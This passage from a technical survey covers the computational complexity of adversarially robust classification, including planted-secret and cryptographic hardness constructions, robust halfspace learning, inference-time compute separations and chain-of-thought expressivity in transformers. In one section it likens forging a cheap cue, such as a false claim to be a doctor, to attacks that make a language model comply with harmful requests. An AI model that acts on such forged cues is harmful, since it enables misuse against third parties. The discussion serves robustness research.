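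A robust classifier therefore has to give up some ordinary accuracy. In the same example with r = n^(−1/2), a classifier that keeps the best ordinary rate has an excess robust error of order n^(−1/3), whereas the best possible order is n^(−3/8). The ratio is n^(1/24), which grows without limit but is only about 1.8 at a million examples.

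## When finding a robust classifier is computationally intractable

The algorithms of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri need few examples, but running them may be computationally intractable. For some tasks, finding a robust classifier may be intractable for any learning algorithm, even though such a classifier exists and a modest data set is enough to identify it.

It is hard to prove that a learning problem has no fast algorithm. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), such a proof for reasonable classes of classifiers must assume at least that P ≠ NP, that is, that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. The alternative is to prove, without any assumption, that a restricted kind of algorithm fails.

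### A subspace that averages do not reveal

In May 2018, Bubeck and colleagues used the statistical query model, which restricts how a learning algorithm can access data. The algorithm submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to τ, but has no access to individual examples. About T/τ² examples are enough to answer T such queries, so roughly ten million are enough for 1,000 queries at τ = 0.01. The restriction is mild, because gradient descent, logistic regression and most other common methods use the data only through averages.

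The construction starts with two distributions on the number line. In the simplest case, one takes the values −1 and +1 with probability 1/2 each. The other is 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian, and every value of one is at least 0.73 away from every value of the other. More generally, two distributions on m and m + 1 suitably chosen values match the Gaussian's first 2m − 1 moments, and the values of one stay at least about 1/√m away from those of the other. Bubeck and colleagues blur both slightly so that they have smooth densities.

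They then choose a secret k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. Along each of its k directions, one class follows the first distribution and the other follows the second. All other directions contain plain Gaussian noise. The k small gaps add up to a distance of about √(k/m) between the classes, so anyone who knows the subspace can classify robustly.

A learner who does not know the subspace has to find it among exponentially many candidates that are nearly perpendicular to one another. For any single query, all but a tiny fraction of the candidates give almost the same average on both classes as pure noise would. The learner therefore needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if the answers are exponentially precise. But the logarithm of the number of candidates is at most of order d, so by the logarithmic rule about d examples contain enough information.

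At this point even ordinary learning is hard. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can use this coordinate to determine the label, but an attacker who may move inputs by slightly more than ρ can erase the difference between the classes in that coordinate, so the learner must again search for the subspace.

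The robust classifier tolerates perturbations of any constant size, or of nearly √(log d) if the queries are somewhat less precise. These perturbations are small compared with the inputs' typical length of √d. For d = 1,000,000, √(log d) is about 3.7 and √d is 1,000.

Some methods, such as nearest-neighbour classification, fall outside the statistical query model. Bubeck and colleagues could not prove that these methods also fail, but they expected them to, because the distances from a new input to the two classes have very similar distributions. In 2018, the only problems known to be exponentially hard for statistical query algorithms but easy for other algorithms involved linear equations over finite fields.

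### Pseudorandom strings with a secret key

Six months later, Bubeck and colleagues replaced the restriction on algorithms with a cryptographic assumption and constructed a task whose robust classifier tolerates larger perturbations. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from random bits. Classifying strings as generated or random is therefore computationally infeasible, but a very robust classifier exists because generated strings are rare. If seeds have 500 bits and outputs have 1,000, a random string is within 100 bit flips of some output with probability at most 2⁻³¹. A classifier that answers "generated" for every string within 50 flips of an output therefore withstands 50 flips in either class.

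Running this classifier would require searching all the outputs, so Bubeck and colleagues use a generator with a secret key. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator multiplies two large primes to get N, repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, starting from the seed, and outputs whether each root is odd or even. Each generated input contains the seed followed by these bits. Anyone who knows the primes can recompute the roots and check the bits. Distinguishing such inputs from random strings without the primes would refute the quadratic residuosity assumption, a standard conjecture in cryptography. About as many examples as the key has bits are enough to determine the key, and an extra coordinate again reveals the label to an ordinary learner. Once an attacker can change that coordinate, no efficient learner does better than chance on every task of this kind, even though a robust classifier exists that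 tolerates changes to a constant fraction of the bits.

Degwekar and colleagues noticed a weakness in this result. The primes help only with an intact string, so an efficient classifier must first undo the attacker's flips by trying every combination of bits that could have been flipped. A 1,000-bit string has about 170 million combinations of three bits, but about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations of ten. The efficient classifier therefore tolerates only a constant number of flips, however long the string is. Whether a better one exists is an open question in number theory.

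They repaired the construction with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so a decoder can recover it after some bits flip. A pseudorandom function F assigns each string x a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. Inputs in one class encode x followed by F(x), and inputs in the other encode x followed by the opposite bit. A label bit precedes each encoding. Someone with the key can decode the input, which removes the attacker's changes, and compare the last bit with F(x). This works for up to m/8 flips in m-bit inputs. Once the attacker has erased the label bit, a learner without the key would have to predict F(x) on strings it has never seen. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is the minimal assumption in cryptography. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

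Another task has no label bit. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Without an attacker, a learner can work out the code from a moderate number of examples by solving linear equations, and can then produce new examples of both classes. If the attacker flips a random set of about 0.1√m bits, separating the classes amounts to learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible. An efficient classifier that has a secret description of the code can withstand on the order of √m flips. Complete knowledge of the unaltered data can therefore be useless for robustness. Degwekar and colleagues consider this task more natural than the others because decoding noisy codewords was a problem that arose independently of robust classification.

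### The win-win argument

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a task has an efficient robust classifier, but a single efficient attacker defeats every classifier that an efficient algorithm can learn. When this attacker modifies the inputs of both classes, the two resulting distributions are very different, since the robust classifier separates them, yet no efficient algorithm with access to examples can tell them apart. Such a pair of distributions is enough to build a one-way function. So either an efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier, or the task yields new cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues doubt that photographs would yield cryptography, so they suggest, as an optimistic reading, that efficient robust learning algorithms for natural tasks exist but have not yet been found.

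The argument has a gap, which they acknowledge. It needs a single efficient attacker that works against all learners, but in practice each network might fail on different alterations, some of them hard to find. Some hardness results also don't come from cryptography. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives lower bounds for learners that must both run fast and use few examples. It assumes only that certain problems are hard in the worst case, whereas cryptography needs problems that are hard on average. Other computational obstacles could therefore remain even if classifying photographs can't be used to build cryptography.

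### Linear and quadratic classifiers

None of these tasks involves a class of classifiers that people use. For linear classifiers (halfspaces), robust learning is computationally easy when some classifier in the class is robustly correct on every training example. Under the maximum norm, the worst attack of size ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, so robustness on a training example is a convex constraint on the weights w, and standard optimization methods can find weights that satisfy every constraint. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) proves that this takes polynomial time and gives robustness at the full radius ε.

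Quadratic classifiers, which use the sign of a degree-2 polynomial in n variables, are easy to learn in the ordinary setting because the polynomial's value at each training point depends linearly on its coefficients. But finding the worst attack on even one point means maximizing a quadratic function over a cube, which is NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues gave an efficient approximation that finds a change at least as damaging as any change of size δ, but the change may be larger than δ by a factor of order √(log n). If some quadratic classifier is perfectly robust on the data at radius δ, a learner that uses this method outputs one that is robust at a radius smaller by the same factor.

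Under standard assumptions, the loss in radius must be at least (log n)^c for some constant c > 0. To prove this, Awasthi and colleagues constructed about n² training points that force every robust quadratic classifier to be close to a chosen polynomial. A learner able to decide whether a robust classifier exists could therefore also solve the hard maximization problem. The proof covers only proper learners. The loss in radius is a much smaller penalty than in the cryptographic tasks. For n = 1,000, √(log n) is only about 2.6.

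Linear classifiers become hard to learn when some labels are wrong. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, studied d-dimensional inputs of length at most 1 and an attacker of radius γ. Matching the best robust halfspace exactly is intractable, so they aimed for an error at radius 0.9γ of about 1.1 times the best halfspace's error at radius γ. For a fixed accuracy, on the order of 1/γ² examples suffice for the Euclidean norm, and (log d)/γ² for the maximum norm. Apart from polynomial factors, the running time is 2 to a power of order 1/γ² for the Euclidean norm, and d to a power of order 1/γ² for the maximum norm. With γ = 0.1 and d = 1,000, and ignoring constants in the exponents, that is about 10³⁰ and 10³⁰⁰ steps. They also showed that proper learners cannot do much better, assuming a strengthened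 version of P ≠ NP.

The exponent comes from guessing which examples to learn from. The algorithm feeds misclassified examples, one at a time, to a simpler learner that needs at most about 1/γ² corrections if every example is consistent with the best halfspace. The algorithm cannot tell which labels are wrong, so it picks misclassified examples at random and starts again until every pick in a run is consistent with that halfspace. Under the maximum norm, the run is longer by a factor of log d.

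This difficulty comes more from the wrong labels than from the attacker. The time bound falls as γ grows because the learner is compared only with halfspaces that are robust at radius γ, and a larger γ makes their performance easier to match. Diakonikolas and colleagues recount that efficient robust algorithms exist for many perturbation sets when labels are correct, or wrong only through random flips. Their earlier paper, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), leaves open how fast improper learners could be.

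### Boundary volume and the local corrector

Improper learners can do well when the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution. Robust error is at most the ordinary error plus the *boundary volume*, the probability that a random input lies within distance r of a point with a different label. For a linear classifier and standard Gaussian inputs, the boundary volume is at most about 0.8r.

The standard method for learning halfspaces when some labels are wrong is polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² and predicts its sign. On Gaussian data it comes within ε of the best halfspace's error in time d^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. However, small changes to the input can flip the polynomial's sign. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives the example of a product of many coordinates, whose sign flips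 whenever any one of them crosses zero. With 100 coordinates, a random input has about a 55% chance of being within 0.01 of an input with a different predicted label, compared with at most 0.8% for a linear classifier.

Lange and Vasilyan fix this with a local corrector. For each input, the corrector adds random noise many times and checks how often the polynomial's label changes. If it changes too often, the input is probably in a small island of wrongly labelled points, and the corrector flips its label. This works only if labels rarely change under noise and few inputs are in islands, so the algorithm imposes both requirements while fitting the polynomial. The final classifier's error is within O(ε) of the best halfspace's, and its boundary volume is O(r + ε). The running time is still d^Õ(1/ε²), which nearly matches a statistical query lower bound for learning halfspaces without any robustness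 requirement.

The corrector works less well for other shapes. If one class is a thin band between two parallel planes r/100 apart, every point in the band looks like part of an island, and the corrector would erase the whole band.

### An extra coordinate that bounds the attack

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) extended the result to all classifiers whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every distance r. The constant K is of order 1 for halfspaces and balls, √(log m) for intersections of m halfspaces, m for arbitrary combinations of m halfspaces, and d^(1/4) for convex sets.

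A natural approach would be to fit a polynomial p whose values vary little, on average, within distance r of an input, but computing a polynomial's largest value over a ball is NP-hard, as it is over a cube. Limiting p's slope everywhere, as in the law of robustness, would be easy, but p would then fit poorly because it could not rise sharply at the boundary between the classes.

Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a. The predictor is p(x) = Q(x, 0). For positive a, Q(x, a) should be an upper bound on p within distance a of x, and Q(x, −a) should be a lower bound. The training data contain labels but no distances to the boundary, so the algorithm cannot fit these bounds directly. It requires instead that Q be at least as steep in a as in x:

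‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

This is enough to bound p(y) for any y within distance r of x. Along the straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0), the change in x can raise Q, but a falls by at least as much as x moves, which lowers Q by at least as much. So p(y) ≤ Q(x, r), and similarly p(y) ≥ Q(x, −r). For the halfspace x₁ ≥ 0, one suitable function (though not a polynomial) is g(x₁ + a), where g rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slopes in x₁ and a are equal, and the interval from g(x₁ − r) to g(x₁ + r) is wide only near the boundary.

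The slope condition and a limit of order Kr on the average width of the interval are both convex constraints, so the algorithm can efficiently minimize the training error under them. It then picks a threshold t between 0 and 1 and answers 1 whenever p(x) ≥ t. An attacker can change the answer only if t lies in the interval for x. For a random t, the average probability of this is of order Kr. The full algorithm lets the slope condition fail slightly, smooths Q to compensate, and uses three thresholds in different strips of the input space. According to Lange and colleagues, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the extra-coordinate method.

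The resulting classifier has error within ε of the best in the class and boundary volume of order Kr. The running time is d to the power Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴). If Kr is at most about ε, the first term dominates, and the running time matches the statistical query lower bound for learning the same class without robustness, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

### How far the hardness depends on contrived tasks

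All the exponential gaps between ordinary and robust learning described here come from tasks with a planted secret, such as a subspace, a pair of primes or the key of a pseudorandom function. Most of these tasks also have a coordinate that reveals the label. Ordinary learning would be infeasible without that coordinate too, so the attacker removes a shortcut around a problem that was already hard. Photographs could have the same structure if the cues that are easy to learn are also easy to corrupt, and the cues that withstand an attack are hard to learn. Nobody has proved this for a natural distribution. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues called this the most important open question for their thesis and noted that there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images is.

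For standard classes of classifiers, the proven computational penalties for robustness are milder or have another cause. With quadratic classifiers, the radius of robustness shrinks by a small factor, and with halfspaces, the difficulty comes from mislabeled examples. On Gaussian data, robustness adds almost nothing to the exponent of the running time for any class with small boundary volume, as long as the perturbation radius r is small enough.

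That last result is still far from applying to image classifiers. It requires Gaussian inputs or, if a recently announced approximation theorem holds, inputs from a somewhat broader family of distributions. Lange and colleagues point out that learning the same class can take exponentially many examples when nothing is assumed about the distribution. The running times are also impractical, although formally polynomial. With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, d^(K²/ε²) is about 10²⁸⁹. The lower bound for ordinary learning is about as large, yet networks easily learn to classify digits, so worst-case bounds of this kind are a poor guide to how much computation it takes to learn from real images, with or without an attacker.

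## Tasks whose robust classifiers take more computation to run

In most of the planted-secret tasks, anyone who holds the secret can classify robustly and quickly. The subspace in the task of Bubeck and colleagues, for example, is hard to find but easy to use. For other tasks no secret helps, because every robust classifier is slow. Degwekar and colleagues proved that there are classification tasks with three properties:

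- a fast classifier labels unaltered inputs correctly;
- no fast classifier is robust;
- a robust classifier exists, but it is slow.

"Fast" here means polynomial time. The theorem needs no cryptographic assumption. Of the theoretical results, it comes closest to predicting that robustness depends on the amount of computation per input.

### A label in the clear and a function that is hard to compute

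The construction uses a function g that assigns a bit to every string of n bits and is hard on average, meaning that no fast algorithm predicts g(x) for a random x noticeably better than guessing. A random function works because any circuit fixed in advance matches it on about half of the strings, and there are too few small circuits for one of them to do much better by luck. For n = 100, almost certainly no circuit with up to 2⁸⁰ gates (about 10²⁴) gets more than 52% of the strings right.

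The inputs have the same form as in the pseudorandom-function task, with g in place of the keyed function. Each example has a label b, chosen by a coin flip, and a random string x. Let c be g(x) if b = 0 and the opposite bit if b = 1. The input is b followed by an m-bit error-correcting encoding of x and c, which again tolerates m/8 flips. For instance, if x = 101, g(x) = 1 and b = 1, then c = 0, and the input is a 1 followed by the encoding of 1010.

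A lazy classifier that outputs the first bit is always right on unaltered inputs.

The attacker sets the first bit to 0, which takes at most one flip and doesn't require computing g or looking at the classifier. The classifier must then work out b from x and c. If a fast classifier could do this better than chance, it would give a fast way to predict g. Given x, the predictor picks c at random, encodes x and c, puts a 0 in front and runs the classifier. It predicts that g(x) = c if the classifier outputs 0, and the opposite if it outputs 1. In the original task c is also a fair coin flip independent of x, so these inputs have exactly the distribution that the attacker produces. The prediction is therefore wrong exactly as often as the classifier is. Since no fast algorithm predicts g, no fast classifier does noticeably better than chance under this attack.

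A slow classifier can ignore the first bit, decode the rest, compute g(x) and compare it with c. It is right even after m/8 flips in the encoding, so its robust error is zero.

### Smaller gaps, and tasks without a planted label

The exponential gap comes entirely from g. Turning a classifier into a predictor for g requires only one encoding, so robust classification takes at least as long as predicting g, minus the time to encode. It takes at most as long as computing g, plus the time to decode. Degwekar and colleagues point out that the argument therefore also works for smaller gaps. It needs only a function that is hard on average for whatever counts as efficient and computable by whatever counts as inefficient. Suppose that predicting g takes at least n² steps and computing it takes n³. With n = 1,000, the lazy classifier takes one step, while a robust one needs at least about a million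 steps, and about a billion are enough. The argument cannot establish gaps smaller than the time it takes to encode.

A drawback of using a random g is that whoever generates the examples must compute it too. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this with a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that rearranges the n-bit strings. The generator picks a string u and encodes f(u) together with a bit of information about u that is infeasible to predict from f(u). Generating examples is easy because the generator has u, but the classifier sees only f(u). This construction relies on the cryptographic assumption that one-way permutations exist.

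The task of telling the codewords of a linear code from their opposites doesn't require the input to contain an unencrypted label. Against about 0.1√m flips, a classifier that uses the secret description of the code can be both robust and fast. Against about 0.1m flips, the nearest codeword still determines the class. But under a stronger assumption about decoding noisy codewords, no fast classifier can identify the class, even one designed after unlimited study of the code. In tasks of this kind, the number of permitted flips can determine whether a robust classifier is hard to find or hard to run.

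An earlier note by Nakkiran, which the joint paper absorbed, applies the idea to real-valued inputs. In the simplest version, the input is (ε·g(z), z) for a random bit string z, and the label is g(z). Changing the first coordinate by ε can erase the label from it, so any robust classifier must compute g(z) from z, which takes exponential time for a suitable g.

In the final version, the input consists of 2n pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. Each number is uniformly distributed on its own, so no single coordinate reveals the label. In half of the pairs, the gap between the two numbers is 2ε if g(z) = 1 and 0 otherwise. In each of the other pairs, the gap is 1/2 or 0, depending on one bit of z. An attacker who can move every number by ε can close the gaps of 2ε by moving the two numbers toward each other, but cannot make a gap of 1/2 look like a gap of 0 if ε is below 1/8. Random noise of the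 same size does not hide the label, because it averages out over the pairs.

### Simple classifiers that are accurate but fragile

Nakkiran's coin-flip task, in which each coordinate agrees with the label with probability 0.51, also has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A linear classifier that adds up k of the coordinates with equal weight is correct when more than half of them agree with the label. An attacker who may shift each coordinate by 1/2 can move the sum by k/2 toward the wrong label, so the classifier stays correct under attack only if more than three quarters of them agree. As k grows, accuracy rises because a majority is more likely to agree, but robustness falls because a three-quarters majority is less likely to.

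| Coordinates used | Standard error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 9 | 48% | 90% |
| 101 | 42% | over 99.999% |
| 10,001 | 2% | practically 100% |

Nakkiran proved that all these classifiers satisfy

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ is about 0.16 for this attack. A standard error of 1% then forces a robust error of at least 52%, although the true figure is far worse. The most robust classifier in the family uses a single coordinate and is barely better than guessing.

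With the rounding step, a classifier that uses 10,001 coordinates has 2% error with or without the attacker, so the trade-off comes from the family of classifiers, not the task. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off observed in practice might also come from the structure of current classifiers, whereas others had argued that it is unavoidable for some tasks. But rounding adds only about one operation per coordinate, and Nakkiran concedes that this may make the example unsatisfying.

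*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) found the same kind of result for a less contrived task. Each input is a linear combination of a few patterns from a dictionary of d patterns, plus noise. Researchers often model images, text and speech this way. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the combination's coefficients. The paper proves that linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials can be accurate on such data but cannot be meaningfully robust, however one trains them, whereas a two-layer ReLU network can be both.

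The network is more robust than a linear classifier because it can set small signals to zero. For example, with d = 10,000, weights of 1 and about 100 nonzero coefficients of size at least 0.1, a typical score is about 1. An attack of Euclidean length 0.02 can add 0.0002 to every coefficient, which moves the linear score by 2. If the classifier first discards coefficients below 0.05, an attack of the same length can move the score by only about 0.2. This robustness does not require a larger network than accuracy does. Ordinary training gives a fragile network, and adversarial training then makes it robust by adjusting its weights.

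### More steps or more parameters

The existence theorem bounds the size of a circuit, or the running time of an algorithm that may carry stored information. Neither measure separates parameters from computation steps. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, remark that a circuit for a single fixed task can store the answers.

When g is a random function, a program with fast access to the 2ⁿ-bit table of g can look up an answer almost at once. A program with far less stored information does little better than guessing, however long it runs, because there are too few such programs to match a random function. So one version of the theorem produces tasks in which additional computation at inference helps little without additional parameters.

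The one-way permutation is the opposite case. A short program can try every string u until f(u) matches the decoded input, which takes up to 2ⁿ attempts but almost no storage. A table with 2ⁿ entries would also work, so the task can be solved with either many steps or many parameters. Predicting that a longer chain of thought helps a language model of fixed size requires a function that the model can compute over many steps but not in a single pass, and the existence theorem does not provide one.

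*On the complexity of hazard-free circuits* (Ikenmeyer, Komarath and colleagues, 2017) gives a related result for circuits in which some input bits may be unknown. A circuit is hazard-free if it gives a definite output whenever all ways of filling in the unknown bits lead to the same answer. Ikenmeyer and colleagues proved, without unproven assumptions, that some functions with polynomial-size circuits require exponentially large hazard-free circuits. They also recall that circuits which run in rounds and use a special kind of memory can avoid this, with size growing only in proportion to the number of unknown bits.

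The result does not directly apply to adversarial inputs, because an attacker submits definite bits, which any correct circuit for the function already handles. A hazard-free circuit must also track uncertainty at each gate, which is more like certifying a prediction than making one.

### Computing after the attacker has moved

Gluch and colleagues also proved a theorem about defenders who do more work after seeing the input. It concerns generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers. The attacker may submit any input that the defender cannot tell from natural ones.

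Every input in their task has a level ℓ, meaning it certifies that someone has carried out ℓ steps of a computation that parallel processing cannot speed up much. A valid answer must certify at least ℓ + √ℓ steps. Natural inputs nearly always have low levels, so a trained model can store one result with a high level and answer all of them with it. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides their level from the model.

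The attacker repeatedly feeds the model its own answers, and the level rises each time. If training had a budget of S steps, the level would exceed anything the trainer could have computed after on the order of √S rounds, so the model must fail in one of those rounds. The attacker encrypts the input on which the model fails and submits the result. A defender who continues the computation from the submitted input for about √S steps withstands the attack, even if the attacker has a budget of order S. With S = 10¹², that is about a million extra steps, ignoring constants and other factors. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions.

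Gluch and colleagues present this as formal evidence that inference-time computation can improve robustness. The theorem covers only published models that need much less than √S computation to run, and the advantage depends on this cap because a model allowed more computation could include the extra steps itself. Robustness therefore again depends on how much computation goes into each answer.

The separation also disappears for classification if the defender is allowed to flag suspicious inputs. The flagging rule can run the slow procedure and compare its answer with the fast model's. Since only one label is correct, a disagreement means that at least one answer is wrong. Gluch and colleagues add that their slow procedure does not use the trained model, so it is a separate computation rather than a model that reasons for longer.

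### Natural tasks and an analogy with language models

These theorems leave open whether any natural task requires more computation to classify robustly. Degwekar and colleagues observe that people seem to be efficient robust classifiers for natural tasks. This is evidence against an exponential gap in computation for photographs, though a gap of ten or a thousand times would be compatible with human vision. Nakkiran thinks functions that take exponential time are unlikely to occur in nature, and proposes a more realistic case in which a function is hard only for neural networks of a certain size. Nobody has shown that recognizing objects involves such a function.

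The construction suggests an analogy with language models. A model might decide whether to comply with a request from a cue that takes little computation to detect, such as a claim that the user is a doctor, when working out what the answer would enable someone to do would lead to a safer decision. Forging the cue corresponds to overwriting the first bit, and the longer reasoning corresponds to computing g. The experiments in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with this analogy. Letting two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer, without any adversarial training, made many kinds of attack succeed less often, though there were important exceptions.

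The analogy is weak in two places, however. First, the slow computation in the theorem is provably necessary, but no one has proved that a safe decision about a request takes more computation than a model performs in a single pass. Second, the error-correcting code guarantees that x survives the attack, so the slow classifier always has the correct x to work from, but someone who writes a whole prompt can also tamper with the facts the model reasons from.

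## What step-by-step reasoning lets a fixed-size model compute

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are networks with a fixed number of layers. A transformer can answer a question immediately, or it can first write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and use that text to answer. The chain adds computation per input but no parameters. Complexity theory describes fairly precisely which problems this extra computation lets a transformer solve. This leads to a conditional argument about robustness: if applying a task's robust rule takes many sequential steps, a model that writes out those steps can be robust when a model that answers immediately cannot.

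### Why an immediate answer is a shallow computation

A transformer splits its input into n tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then updates each position separately. The model processes all positions in parallel, which makes large models practical to train. But information passes through only as many stages as the model has layers, however long the input is.

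In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that this limits what the model can compute. They assumed that every number in the model has on the order of log n bits, enough to store a position in the input. They then replaced the model with a circuit of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least k of its input bits are 1. A few levels of these gates can add n numbers, multiply or divide, so a circuit of constant depth can compute one layer. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits, one per layer, keeps the depth constant and the number of gates polynomial in n. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC0. P is the class of problems that a sequential algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that P is much larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it.

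*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives a tighter limit for models that round every sum to a constant number of bits. These models stay within AC0, a smaller class whose circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string has an odd number of ones, so this limit does not depend on a conjecture. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.

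### What written steps add

When a model reads back a token it has written, the result of one pass through all the layers becomes an input to the next. A chain of T tokens therefore allows T passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of problems the model can solve depends on T.

A chain of about log n tokens adds almost nothing. If the tokens are bits and n = 1,000, there are about a million possible chains of 20 tokens. A shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and use the one in which every token matches what the model would have written, so the model stays inside TC0. With about n tokens, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and remembers only which of finitely many states it is in. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can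 solve exactly the problems in P.

In the proof of the last result, the model simulates a Turing machine, the standard model of a sequential computer, by generating one token for each step the machine takes. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current location, the model looks up the last step at which the machine was there. It does this by turning each location number into a unit vector. Two of these vectors have an inner product of 1 only if their location numbers are equal, so attention can pick out the match. The same weights work for inputs of every length.

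Li and colleagues gave a different construction, in which each token is the output of one gate in a circuit. Attention fetches the gate's two input values, and the small network computes the result. The model stores the circuit's wiring in a table with one row per position, so the table grows with the number of steps, and each input length needs its own model. The claim that a model of fixed size gains from extra steps therefore depends on the Turing machine construction. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had proved results for particular tasks, both limits on what models can compute without a chain of thought and positive results with one. The tasks included arithmetic, linear equations and dynamic programming, which solves a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones.

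No single polynomial number of steps is enough for all of P. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (November 2026) proved that for any ε > 0, transformers with n^(1+ε) steps solve strictly more problems than transformers with n steps. The classical time hierarchy theorem, that Turing machines solve more problems when given more time, directly shows only that t⁹ steps are better than t. The sharper result follows by contradiction. If n^(1+ε) steps were no better than n, adding blank symbols to the inputs would show that n^(1+2ε) steps are no better than n^(1+ε), and repeating the argument would eventually contradict the coarser result.

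### Composing permutations

Suppose five balls lie in a row, in the order abcde, and each input token is an instruction to rearrange them. The instructions "swap the first and second", "swap the second and third" and "swap the first and third" turn the row into bacde, then bcade, then acbde. A model with a chain of thought can write down the new row after each instruction. Each step depends only on the previous row and the next instruction, so the steps don't get harder as the list of instructions grows.

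A model that answers at once has to work in parallel. It can merge neighbouring instructions into single rearrangements, then keep merging the results in pairs. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions and one more each time the number doubles, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform. A faster parallel method might exist, but Barrington proved in 1986 that a constant-depth threshold circuit for this problem would yield one for every problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates solve in logarithmic depth. Complexity theorists conjecture that constant-depth threshold circuits, whose class is called TC0, cannot solve every problem in NC1, in which case no such method exists.

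Li and colleagues trained transformers on this task. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Giving the model the intermediate rows as extra training labels, without letting it read them back, did not solve the problem. The chain therefore did more than supply extra information during training.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) measured how far extra layers or width can replace step-by-step reasoning. Its task, A5, uses only the 60 even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps produces). According to the paper's fitted curves, a model with 6 layers and a width of 128 could track a sequence of about 9 permutations. Increasing the width to 1,024 raised this limit to about 30 but multiplied the parameters in the layers by about 64. At a width of 512, going from 6 to 24 layers raised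 the limit from about 23 to about 310, with only four times the parameters in the layers.

### Blank tokens, repeated layers and the shortest possible chains

A model can also do extra computation without writing a chain of thought. Padding appends blank tokens to the input, which adds workspace, and looping runs the same block of layers several times, which adds sequential depth (*Looped Transformers*, 2026). Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found similar results across different attention types and model widths, with AC0 in place of TC0 when the precision is constant.

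Looping takes a model beyond TC0 if standard conjectures hold. About log n loops are enough to decide whether a network of n points contains a path from one point to another. Each loop doubles the length of the paths the model can detect, by checking whether two paths it has already found meet. For 1,000 points, this takes only ten loops but a billion blank tokens, because the construction uses n³ of them. A chain of log n tokens leaves the model inside TC0, so it cannot solve this problem unless TC0 is larger than theorists expect. Longer chains can solve every problem in P, whereas looping a number of times polynomial in log n solves only problems with fast parallel algorithms.

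The content of the chain therefore matters as well as its length. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no transformer can do better than the best shallow circuit for the task if the finished chain is replaced with blank tokens or a restatement of the question. In the paper's experiments on A5, four-layer transformers trained with a chain solved every length tested, from 8 to 128. Erasing the chain reduced their accuracy to chance.

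Few results show how long a chain of thought has to be. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only one position. It proves, without relying on any conjecture, that computing the parity of N bits takes a chain whose length is proportional to N. The proof fixes a fraction of the input bits so that the attention heads always attend to those bits. If the chain is much shorter than N, fixing some more bits determines every token in it, and therefore the answer, while many input bits are still free. Parity isn't determined until every bit is fixed, so a chain this short can't compute it. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists similar bounds for multiplication, medians and finding paths.

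These bounds do not transfer directly to robust classification, because they use functions whose value can change when any single bit is flipped. A robust classifier's label must stay the same under an attacker's bit flips, so it cannot depend on individual bits in that way.

### From expressive power to robustness

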